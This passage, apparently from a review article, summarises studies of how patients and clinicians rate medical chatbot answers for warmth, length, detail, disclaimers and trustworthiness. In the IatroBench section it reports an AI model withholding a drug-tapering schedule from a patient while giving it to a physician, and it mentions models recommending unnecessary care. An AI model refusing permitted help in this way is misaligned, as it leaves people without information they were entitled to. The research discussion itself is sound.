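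The researchers classified warnings as fear, including a statement that COVID-19 can be lethal, so a reply with more safety information could score higher. The higher fear count for Gemini's replies therefore does not show that they frightened people, and the study did not ask patients how the replies made them feel. Clinicians might welcome those warnings, as the physicians in the diabetes study did, while an anxious patient might find them alarming.

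The physicians' first replies often consisted of questions, like those a doctor asks when taking a history. The researchers counted these as neutral, but a patient could reasonably take them as a sign of interest. Gueorguieva and colleagues count questions as a way of showing concern, and the models in their first study seldom asked any. Whether a physician's reply seems cold can therefore depend on what the researchers count as concern.

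The chatbots' replies were warmer than the physicians' but also longer and harder to read. Gemini's replies averaged 889 words, ChatGPT's 477 and the physicians' 194. The physicians wrote at about a US ninth-grade level, ChatGPT at nearly a tenth-grade level and Gemini above an eleventh-grade level. The American Medical Association recommends sixth grade or below for patient materials. Patients who struggle with the text may never reach the encouragement that the chatbots usually put at the end.

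### Who readers think is speaking

Ruben and colleagues also tested how much a reply's perceived warmth depends on who people think wrote it. They randomly assigned online volunteers to read one Reddit question with either ChatGPT's or the physician's reply, and told them, truthfully or not, that a chatbot or a physician had written it. The volunteers imagined being the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 1,454 people.

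| Who wrote the reply | Average empathy score when readers thought a physician wrote it | Average empathy score when readers thought a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Readers found ChatGPT's text most empathetic when they believed that a physician had written it. Trust, liking and perceived quality followed the same pattern. But replacing a physician's text with ChatGPT's raised the empathy score by about one point, while believing that a physician was the author raised it by only about 0.3.

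The researchers kept only people who passed several checks, including correctly recalling who had supposedly written the reply. This left 476 people in the groups who thought they were reading a chatbot's reply and 978 in the other two groups. If more people in the chatbot groups failed the checks, those who remained may differ from the rest, and the effect of the label could be somewhat larger or smaller than it appears.

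Other research supports the main finding. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies in which 6,282 participants found identical AI replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Those studies were about emotional support, not medical care.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians also gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. They read psychological advice from experts and from AI without knowing which was which, found the two about equally empathetic, and guessed the author no better than chance. However, they may have assumed that the advice they liked came from an expert. Ruben and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the supposed author at random.

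Results vary when the labels are accurate. In the Reddit experiment, ChatGPT's text still scored 0.72 points higher than the physicians' (3.30 against 2.58). Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that AI was still rated higher when raters knew the author, but they also describe a study in which people felt equally heard by a human and an AI when both were accurately labelled. In the label experiment by Sun and colleagues, accurately labelled professionals were trusted slightly more than GPT-4, but their answers were about as long as GPT-4's, whereas the Reddit physicians' were short and seemed rushed.

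### When warmth seems hollow

People can rate AI's comfort highly and still prefer to get it from a person. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), members of the public and students imagined distressing events, such as the sudden death of a parent. For each event, they chose to receive a reply from one of two accurately labelled decks, "human" or "AI". They chose the human deck 57 per cent of the time in the first experiment, 58 per cent in the second and 62 per cent in the third. Yet they rated the AI replies they received as more empathetic than the human ones and as showing more effort.

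The preference for humans was modest, since participants chose AI in roughly four trials out of ten. AI's lead in the ratings also depended on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, AI scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. In the third experiment, which used human replies chosen for their quality and replies written by trained crisis responders, the lead was only 0.18 points.

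Some users dislike warmth from a chatbot. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for managing stress, one participant found its "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another found a message kind even though they knew it was automated. Objections like the first are often about who is offering the comfort. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, 26 of 36 patients and support persons assumed that only humans could have empathy. A more polished reply is unlikely to satisfy someone who believes this.

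*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues the opposite, that an AI could plausibly count as empathetic. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which does not require a clinician to share the patient's distress. This definition is a fair standard for judging whether a message is well written, but it leaves out much of what the transplant patients and support persons meant by the "human touch", which included non-verbal cues and sensitivity to the situation.

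### Routine questions and frightening ones

The most favourable ratings of AI's tone come mainly from people reading a single answer to someone else's question. Patients with multiple sclerosis, for example, rated replies to four common questions, which is close to how someone might use a chatbot for a routine query. Readers in that setting find a warm tone pleasant but do not depend on it.

Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewed 20 people in Türkiye who had been diagnosed in the previous six months and had used a chatbot since. Many turned to AI while they waited for a physician to explain a test result. One woman learned that she had breast cancer when she uploaded her biopsy report to a chatbot. The chatbot's answers gave patients some temporary relief, but lasting reassurance came mainly from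 the physician's explanation.

These patients' experience suggests that a chatbot can reduce the uncertainty of waiting without relieving the fear behind it. Some of them also hid their use of AI from their care team because they feared being judged. ChatGPT used non-judgemental language more than the Reddit physicians did, and these patients seem to have wanted it from their clinicians too. However, the interviewer was an oncologist at the clinic who was treating some of the participants, so patients may have been reluctant to criticise physicians or to say that a chatbot had comforted them more.

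Chatbots' lead may disappear in the most serious situations. For *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) wrote three scenarios about patients close to death in intensive care, with 15 questions from patients or relatives. Experienced intensive care physicians wrote some of the replies, GPT-5 wrote others in August 2025, and the rest were GPT-5 drafts revised by different physicians. The instructions asked both the physicians and GPT-5 for empathy. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside health care rated all the replies without knowing who had written them.

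Neither the health professionals nor the lay raters found a significant difference in empathy between the physicians' replies and GPT-5's, and the health professionals gave each set of replies a median of 3.2 out of 5. This may be because the physicians, unlike the Reddit volunteers, had clear instructions to write with empathy. Both groups of raters rated the revised drafts highest, and the health professionals gave them a median of 4.3.

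The professionals agreed more on how to rank the three kinds of reply than the lay raters did. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.70 among professionals and 0.33 among lay raters, though the second figure is uncertain because there were only 15 lay raters. Individuals within each group also judged the tone of the same reply very differently. In both groups, differences between the replies accounted for only about 28 per cent of the variation in empathy scores, and the rest came from differences between raters and from chance.

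The revised drafts may have scored highest because of GPT-5's wording, the physicians' changes or the extra round of work. Comparing them with replies that one physician drafted and another revised would help separate these explanations. The cases were also invented, so the study cannot show which replies would comfort a family facing the decision.

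## How much detail makes an answer useful?

Caregivers who rated AI answers about children's infections complained that answers lacked detail almost as often as they complained that answers were too long. For *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) recruited 191 US adults, each the main caregiver of a child under 18. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 40 questions about illnesses such as flu and ear infections, each in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based (with references) and empathetic. Each caregiver read six answers and scored them from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction.

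### What caregivers valued and what satisfied them

Before reading any answers, caregivers rated how important each quality was to them. More than 80 per cent rated accuracy and credibility high or very high, while nearly half rated warmth low or very low. Huang and colleagues then estimated how closely each quality's score tracked overall satisfaction when the other seven scores stayed the same.

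| Quality | What caregivers scored | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | How well it answered the question, for example by guiding next steps or showing urgency | 2.53 | 1.95 to 3.27 |
| Thoroughness | Detail and depth | 2.15 | 1.69 to 2.73 |
| Accuracy | How correct it seemed | 1.81 | 1.38 to 2.36 |
| Readability and style | Tone, structure and formatting | 1.75 | 1.43 to 2.13 |
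| Credibility | How believable it seemed | 1.52 | 1.19 to 1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | How much care it showed | 1.48 | 1.27 to 1.72 |
| Clarity | How easy it was to understand | 1.45 | 1.14 to 1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness | How many aspects it covered | 1.05 | 0.82 to 1.33 |

An odds ratio of 2.53 means that each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction score by 2.53. Suppose a caregiver has a 50 per cent chance of rating an answer at least 4 out of 5 overall. One more point for usefulness would raise that chance to about 72 per cent, while one more point for comprehensiveness would raise it to only 51 per cent.

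Huang and colleagues defined thoroughness as depth and comprehensiveness as breadth. A thorough answer about a child's fever might explain in depth how to spot dehydration and why it matters, while a comprehensive one might have a line each on causes, diet, vaccines and going back to school. Caregivers' satisfaction rose with depth but hardly at all with breadth. However, the two scores overlap, since an answer with more depth often seems to cover more as well. The result for comprehensiveness therefore means that extra breadth added little once an answer seemed thorough, not that caregivers were happy with gaps.

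The results also do not show that accuracy matters less than usefulness. The confidence intervals for the two overlap, and caregivers scored how accurate an answer seemed, which few of them could verify. Each person also rated all of an answer's qualities together, so someone who liked the answer may have rated it higher on every one.

### Too long and not detailed enough

Of the caregivers' 415 critical comments, 120 were about answers that were too long or slow to get to the point, and 116 were about a lack of detail. This may be partly because they read both brief and long answers. Huang and colleagues found that caregivers who complained about detail often wanted a particular kind of information rather than a longer answer. Some wanted to know what to do next and when to get medical help, while others wanted sources or the reason for a recommendation. One caregiver compared a short, unexplained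 reply to "the Temu answer to an Amazon question". Another described feeling overwhelmed by a long answer while looking after a sick child.

An answer can therefore be long and still omit what a caregiver needs to know, such as how many days to wait before phoning the clinic. Some caregivers suggested starting with a short answer and letting people ask for more. The study could not test this because the answers were fixed texts that nobody could reply to.

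Two studies in hospital settings also suggest that many patients are satisfied with less detail. In *Application of artificial intelligence as postoperative support for patients undergoing thoracic surgery*, 15 patients said that ChatGPT had answered only what they asked, and just one wanted more. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, patients asked a chatbot questions under a physician's supervision before consenting to a procedure. The physicians reported that patients liked the more concise answers from a version that looked up reference material first. Those answers were also more specific to the patients' situation, so brevity may not be the only reason. Patients may also want more information even after a satisfying answer, since half of the chest surgery patients said they would still look elsewhere.

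### Warmth and disclaimers

Caregivers disagreed about warmth more than about any other quality. It had the lowest average score (3.77), and about a fifth of the scores were on the dissatisfied side. In their comments, 118 praised a natural or comforting tone, 77 found an answer too cold and 37 found one too emotional. Some caregivers felt the chatbot had taken their feelings into account. But 18 of the 191 did not want an AI to express empathy at all, and some of them found the medical information less believable when it did. One said no medical professional would talk that way.

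Huang and colleagues call these reactions polarised, which is a little too strong. Their agreement index is 1 when everyone gives the same score, 0 when scores are spread evenly, and −1 when raters split into two opposite camps. Warmth averaged 0.38, so caregivers agreed only loosely but had not split into camps. Warmer answers tended to satisfy people more, even though caregivers had ranked warmth among the least important qualities.

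Caregivers often thought a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor, was responsible when an answer covered doses or potentially serious symptoms. After a plain factual answer, some found it patronising or felt that the chatbot had not taken their question seriously. One caregiver said that routine disclaimers made every answer seem equally uncertain. If so, they work against calibrated trust, because people can no longer use a warning to tell a risky answer from a safe one.

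The evidence on disclaimers is limited to 23 comments in favour and 18 against, and the researchers did not compare the same answer with and without a disclaimer. The abstract's claim that disclaimers increased trust in higher-risk situations is therefore an interpretation of the comments, not a measured effect. Chatbots may also give fewer disclaimers now than when caregivers first grew tired of them. Burns and colleagues found very few in replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

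### Finding the right length

Few studies directly measure whether patients find an answer the right length. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) did so in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, using 200 questions from German patients about weight-loss surgery. GPT-4o and two specialists answered the questions, and 189 patients rated the answers without knowing who had written them. On a length scale from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), where 3 was ideal, the specialists' answers averaged 2.4 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.4.

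| Questions | Specialists' length score | Distance from ideal | GPT-4o's length score | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (200) | 2.4 | 0.6 too short | 3.4 | 0.4 too long |
| Easy (97) | 2.3 | 0.7 too short | 3.3 | 0.3 too long |
| Medium (90) | 2.5 | 0.5 too short | 3.4 | 0.4 too long |
| Hard (13) | 2.6 | 0.4 too short | 3.5 | 0.5 too long |

Neither GPT-4o nor the specialists gave answers of the ideal length. GPT-4o's were 0.4 of a point too long and the specialists' were 0.6 too short, so GPT-4o came closer overall by only 0.2 of a point. Vedder and colleagues report that GPT-4o did better at every level of difficulty, but the specialists were slightly closer to the ideal on the hard questions. There were only 13 hard questions, so that result could easily change with more of them. The researchers' significance test compared the two scores with each other, so it confirms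 that patients found GPT-4o's answers longer, but not that they were reliably closer to the ideal.

The scores also allow a rough estimate of the ideal length. Vedder and colleagues give average lengths of 262 characters for the specialists and 607 for GPT-4o, but these averages give the 13 hard questions as much total weight as the 97 easy ones. Counting every question equally gives about 228 and 584 characters. If patients' scores rose steadily with length, a score of 3 would correspond to about 440 characters, or roughly 65 words. The ideal length would depend on the question and the answer's content, but would probably be much shorter than a typical chatbot reply.

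Longer answers did not always include the most relevant detail. One patient asked whether it was safe to take the antibiotic cefuroxime for an ear infection after surgery. The specialist explained that a gastric bypass can reduce how much of a medicine the body absorbs, but that cefuroxime should still work. GPT-4o's longer answer also said it was usually fine and advised following the instructions and watching for side effects, but it did not mention absorption, the only part of the question specific to someone who has had this surgery.

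Patients rated GPT-4o's answers as much more complete than the specialists' (4.5 out of 5 against 3.4), and 65 per cent preferred them overall. Another specialist, who also rated the answers blind, found the two sets similarly complete. This specialist corrected 13 of GPT-4o's answers and nine of the specialists'. One of GPT-4o's answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. Patients apparently rated the answers after these corrections, so their scores do not show whether they would have noticed the omission.

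### When the longer answer is less reliable

Patients also preferred longer answers in a study of answers about the risks of medical radiation. For *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues (2026) recruited 328 patients at hospitals in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon. Each patient read two answers to one of five common questions, one from the website of an official or professional body and one from GPT-3.5, without knowing which was which. On a seven-point scale, patients rated ChatGPT's longer answers 0.70 points higher for satisfaction and 0.65 points higher for trust.

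In their comments, patients called the website answers too superficial 57 times and ChatGPT's 10 times. They called ChatGPT's answers too long 16 times and the website answers once. Experts in an earlier study had found ChatGPT's material on the same subject too long and complex, but Jankowski and colleagues conclude that length was not a major drawback for patients. The largest gap in satisfaction was on a question where ChatGPT's answer was nine times as long as the website's.

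Patients liked the human and chatbot answers equally on only one question, from someone worried about a history of scans. Jankowski and colleagues suggest this was because the human answer sounded more like a chatbot's, with a more empathetic style. But it was also by far the longest of the five human answers and discussed the scans the person had listed, so its detail may have mattered as much as its tone.

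One question shows the danger of relying on these preferences. It asked whether a mother needs to stop breastfeeding after a CT scan with an iodine-based dye. The website answer, citing the American College of Radiology, said that the dye is considered safe for mother and baby, and that a worried mother can wait 24 hours before breastfeeding. ChatGPT said that the usual recommendation is to stop briefly because the dye can pass into breast milk, and advised her to ask her healthcare provider. Patients gave ChatGPT's answer 5.9 for satisfaction and 5.3 for trust, compared with 4.7 and 4.2 for the website's. A mother who followed the answer that patients preferred could interrupt breastfeeding for no medical reason.

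Many caregivers in the study by Huang and colleagues wanted reasons for advice, and ChatGPT's answer gave a plausible one. But a reason helps readers judge advice only if they know enough to assess the reason. The patients received their question at random, however, so many who judged this answer had no personal interest in breastfeeding. ChatGPT's answer to this question also came first on the paper forms, which most people used, and the order may have affected the scores. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one might well give the correct advice.

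### How much detail clinicians prefer

Physicians also often prefer AI answers, at least to other physicians' replies on a public forum. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, asked 52 physicians in several regions to rank three unlabelled answers to questions from Reddit's AskDocs forum, one each from GPT-4, Meta AI and a verified physician. The average rank, where 1 was best, was 1.63 for GPT-4, 1.83 for Meta AI and 2.53 for the physicians. GPT-4's answer ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons.

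The study was meant to compare regions, but the groups were too small. GPT-4's average rank was 1.55 among 25 physicians in North America, 1.59 among 13 in Africa and 1.91 among eight in Asia. Europe and the category "Americas" had one physician each. The abstract gives their average ranks for Meta AI as 1.33 and 1.75, while the results section gives 1.67 for both. Since each physician ranked answers to only three questions, an average of 1.75 is impossible. The safest conclusion is that physicians in North America, Africa and Asia all tended to rank AI above the forum replies.

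*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports clinicians' choices on a website where they ask their own questions and choose between answers from two AI models. By November 2025, clinicians had made 1,571 choices and explained 153 of them. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth or detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. But length no longer predicted clinicians' choices once the researchers accounted for formatting and for which model had written the answer. Clinicians therefore seem to want more substance, which often takes more words.

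These answers were for clinicians themselves, and the typical preferred answer was about ten times as long as the ideal estimated above for surgery patients. Clinicians make different choices when they prepare text for patients. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some GPT-4o drafts by hand and changed others by giving GPT-4o instructions. Their changes to the drafts included 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections. Editing by hand shortened the drafts they changed from an average of 356 characters to 264. One surgeon said that a patient who asks about swimming needs a definite answer, "no, not for the first month", instead of a cautious paragraph.

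But the surgeons could also be too brief. The answers they wrote from scratch averaged only 90 characters, and colleagues who rated all the answers blind found these less accurate, less complete and more likely to cause harm than the answers based on AI drafts. One answer told patients they did not need complete bed rest and could resume their daily activities. Raters marked it as inaccurate and potentially harmful. A patient could take "daily activities" to include swimming, which another surgeon would forbid for a month.

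### Why a missing warning matters more than an extra paragraph

Patients can skip a paragraph they don't need, but they can't fill in a missing contraindication (a reason not to use a treatment) they have never heard of, such as the one about metformin and scans in the Chinese diabetes study. Physicians therefore count some omissions as errors, even when everything in the answer is true.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested the safety of AI models' advice on 100 real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for help. Specialists rated 4,249 actions that a physician might take, and a model could lose marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out an appropriate one. Depending on the model, between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions.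 The questions came from physicians, who need advice on tests and treatments that a patient could not order, so the rates do not apply directly to patients' conversations with chatbots. But a specialist may still be unimpressed by a well-written answer in which every sentence is correct, because it can leave out an appropriate action.

Longer answers alone would not solve the problem. *LiveMedBench* (2026) examined the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models. The most common cause of failure, at 35 to 48 per cent, was neglecting the patient's circumstances, such as other illnesses or contraindications. Invented facts and gaps in medical knowledge each accounted for about 8 per cent or less. A model that overlooks a patient's kidney disease can add more sound general advice and still omit a warning the patient needs.

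Extra text also creates more chances for error. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) suggests that psychiatrists may be less likely to judge an answer fully accurate as it becomes more detailed. For example, if each statement has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong (an invented figure), an answer with five statements has about a 90 per cent chance of being entirely correct, compared with about 67 per cent for an answer with 20. An extra paragraph can also bury a warning, particularly for a reader who is tired or frightened. Physicians are right to treat a missing contraindication as a more serious fault than excess detail, but a patient's request for a shorter answer can also serve safety.

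### When the next step is the dangerous part

Patients and physicians agree on many next steps. The caregivers who complained about missing advice wanted to know which symptoms to watch for, what they could safely do at home and when to seek help, and few physicians would object to any of this advice. They disagree when the next step changes a patient's treatment. Physicians in the Chinese diabetes study, for example, did not want AI to advise on insulin adjustments. Clear instructions are easier to follow, so they are more dangerous when incomplete, as ERNIE Bot's sometimes were in that study.

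Telling patients to ask their doctor can fail both patients and clinicians, even though it seems like a safe compromise. One question in the cataract study was whether a patient could take their usual blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery. Sharma and colleagues give one answer, which told the patient to follow the doctor's instructions, as an example of an incomplete answer. The patient still doesn't know whether to take the tablet that morning and has to guess. They may guess wrong, which is a problem for the surgeon too.

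Sending people to a doctor too readily can also leave them with lost wages, a bill or needless worry. One caregiver in the study by Huang and colleagues did not want to rush the children to hospital "every time they sneeze". *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared the advice of AI models and physicians on whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit or needed further medical resources. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

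Cases are hardest when the patient has already tried to see a doctor. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which tests for harm caused by what AI models leave out, describes a patient who has taken a high dose of alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next available appointment is six weeks away and the GP will not prescribe the drug. With ten days of tablets left, the patient asks how to cut down safely, knowing that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus declined all five times to give the patient a schedule, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked about the same kind of patient.

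Gringras wrote 22 pairs of this kind, each with a patient's version and a physician's version. On a scale from 0 (no harm by omission) to 4, the five models that Gringras could compare scored an average of 0.38 points worse when the patient asked. With a second AI grader, the gap was 0.22. Claude Opus gave physicians details that it left out for patients, so it clearly had the information. Llama 4 did poorly on both versions, so its gap could reflect a lack of knowledge instead. The physician's version also used clinical language and implied that a professional would supervise the patient, which is a good reason to give more information. Gringras chose situations in which caution and helpfulness were likely to conflict, so the gap would probably be smaller for everyday questions.

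Even in the alprazolam case, it is not clear that the patient should have received the schedule. All five replies warned against stopping suddenly, listed signs of an emergency and suggested places to get a temporary prescription, including a pharmacy, urgent care and the retired psychiatrist's office, which is far more useful than "ask your doctor". The benchmark's model answer describes a ten-day schedule as an incomplete emergency measure, because ten days is too short to come off the drug safely.

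The main evaluation marked 551 replies as harmful by omission, but the second grader found no such harm in 477 of them. Two physicians scored 100 replies using the second grader's scoring guide, and they agreed with that grader about as closely as they agreed with each other, or more closely. Under that guide, a reply that declines to give the information but refers the patient to help they can get counts as little or no harm.

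## How far do patients rely on AI advice, and how far do clinicians want them to?

Many people use AI for health questions without putting much trust in the answers. Between 27 October and 22 December 2025, Gallup and West Health surveyed 5,660 US adults. One in four had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice, which West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts at more than 66 million people. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports that, of those who had done so in the past 30 days, 33 per cent trusted the information, 34 per cent distrusted it and 33 per cent did neither. Only 4 per cent strongly trusted its accuracy.

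### Why people use advice they don't fully trust

Gallup asked recent users whether they had turned to AI for each of a list of reasons, and they could say yes to several.

| Reason for using AI | Share of recent users |
|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 71% |
| Wanted additional information | 71% |
| Preferred to do their own research before seeing a doctor | 59% |
| Preferred to do their own research after seeing a doctor | 56% |
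| Wanted help outside normal business hours | 42% |
| Didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit | 27% |
| Had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider | 21% |
| Couldn't access a doctor or provider | 16% |
| Were unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 14% |

Looking up health information takes much less trust than acting on it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects and then checks with a pharmacist loses little if the chatbot is wrong. Many recent users seem to use AI this way, since 84 per cent still saw a healthcare provider, and 46 per cent said AI had made them more confident when talking to one. The most common topics were fairly ordinary, with 59 per cent asking about nutrition or exercise and 58 per cent about physical symptoms. People can find such answers helpful without being sure of them, and Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that people who use chatbots for health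 generally consider the information useful.

In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32 per cent of recent users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a medical visit, compared with 2 per cent in households earning $180,000 or more. People who can't afford a visit may use AI even if they doubt its advice.

Raynes and Maese suggest that many Americans are making healthcare decisions based on AI without full confidence in it. The published figures do not quite support this, because they do not include a separate trust figure for the people who acted on the advice. The 14 per cent of recent users who skipped a visit because of AI could all be among the 33 per cent who trusted it.

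### The visits that people skipped

In the survey, 14 per cent of recent users of AI for health said that its advice had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. Both accounts of the survey convert this to about 14 million adults, which is inconsistent with the figure of 66 million adults who have ever used AI for health. Even if all 66 million were recent users, 14 per cent would be about 9 million. Reaching 14 million would take about 100 million recent users.

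The two questions may have measured different things. More than half of users relied on AI summaries in web searches, which some people might not think of when a pollster first asks about "an AI tool or chatbot". Neither account explains the gap, so the 14 per cent is safer to quote than the 14 million.

Gallup also did not ask what was wrong with these people or check what happened next, so it is unclear how many made a mistake. Staying at home with a cold saves a trip, but with chest pain it may delay urgent care. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without AI, and those who were already reluctant to seek care may have overstated its influence.

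The other outcomes people reported have the same problem. About 19 per cent said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, but few patients can tell which tests were unnecessary. Another 11 per cent believed AI had given them unsafe advice. That figure leaves out unsafe advice that people didn't recognise, and may include sound advice that seemed alarming.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32 per cent of adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. About 42 per cent of those who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. This is three times the share who skipped a visit in the Gallup survey, but it can include people whose questions did not need a doctor,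 such as how much protein is in lentils. Only Gallup asked about visits that would otherwise have taken place.

### What happens when people and chatbots work together

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford tested whether people act well on AI advice by observing them use it. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally turn to at home.

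Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models did no better than the control group, identifying a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. Some left out details the chatbot needed, and others did not use its correct suggestions.

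The models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. The reason for the gap may last longer, since even a better model depends on what the user types. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague sense that something is wrong and the tidy case description on which researchers usually test models. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

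An assistant can help by asking good questions, but only if it asks them early. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a user types "I feel dizzy" and the chatbot replies with relevant medical content. The user only needs to respond to the request for more detail, but that comes at the end of the reply, and a dizzy person may not read that far.

Newer models do well when the questions are already complete. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended a suitable level of care in 88.7 per cent of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82.0 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 75.3 per cent. In the high-risk cases, they recommended too little care 8, 16 and 22 per cent of the time respectively. No patients took part, so the test does not show whether a frightened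 person would describe the problem as clearly or follow the advice.

### Telling good advice from bad

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about misplaced trust in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients, and four physicians sorted its answers into high and low accuracy. In the second of three experiments, 96 online participants each read ten answers, some by doctors and some by GPT-3, without knowing the source.

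| Answer | Share who judged it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants rated GPT-3's less accurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. But the "low accuracy" group was broad and could include answers that most physicians had marked "maybe" accurate. Some of the doctors' answers were also hurried and hard to follow, and participants understood them less well than GPT-3's. According to the abstract, the AI's answers would lead people to seek unnecessary medical attention, but the differences between the three groups on that question could be due to chance, and nobody assessed whether a visit was necessary.

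Participants might have been warier if the answers had carried an AI label, which made readers warier in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, but notes that this evidence rests largely on intentions rather than behaviour.

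People can detect some errors if they have something to check against. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed participants real hospital discharge instructions beside a version by GPT-4o. Half the participants saw an accurate version, and half saw one with deliberate errors in important medical details. The first experiment used 338 students and three errors per text, and the second used 563 online workers and six errors. Both the students and the online workers trusted the accurate versions more.

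But the participants who said they relied most on AI in daily life were worse at telling accurate versions from inaccurate ones. Among the online workers, a person with average dependence trusted the accurate version 0.20 points more than the inaccurate one on a five-point scale. That difference shrank by 0.46 for each extra point of dependence, so by this estimate it would disappear at about 0.43 points above average. Putting the altered passages in bold did not help.

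The researchers measured people's dependence on AI but did not vary it, so they can't show that using AI dulls judgement. People who are less inclined to check things may use AI more. Some of the trust questions were general, such as whether people trust AI tools, and a single faulty text might not change those answers. Still, participants had the correct text next to the wrong one, which patients using a chatbot at home normally don't have.

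People also sometimes change their minds when AI disagrees with them. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard a spoken recommendation. The researchers had scripted the recommendations to agree with the participant's choice half the time and contradict it the other half. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed. A human-sounding voice and a mechanical one had about the same effect.

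Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But an unbiased person would also change a diagnosis far more often after a contradiction, because there is little reason to change it after someone has agreed. The more worrying result is that confidence rose when the AI agreed and barely moved when it disagreed. If an AI agrees with someone who wrongly thinks their chest pain is indigestion, they may become surer and wait longer to get help. The study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers are not medical professionals and did not mark any diagnosis as correct.

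Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found a similar preference for expected advice in an experiment with 1,502 US adults. Participants read advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, and rated the human nurse's advice as the most credible. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as who gave it, and sometimes more. In one scenario, the advice for a person with chest discomfort was either to go to the emergency room, as most people would expect, or to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Participants found the surprising advice less credible, although both versions were meant to be accurate, and the gap was wider than for a low-risk question about eating eggs. An assistant may have the least influence when its advice is correct but unexpected.

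### An AI second opinion in the consulting room

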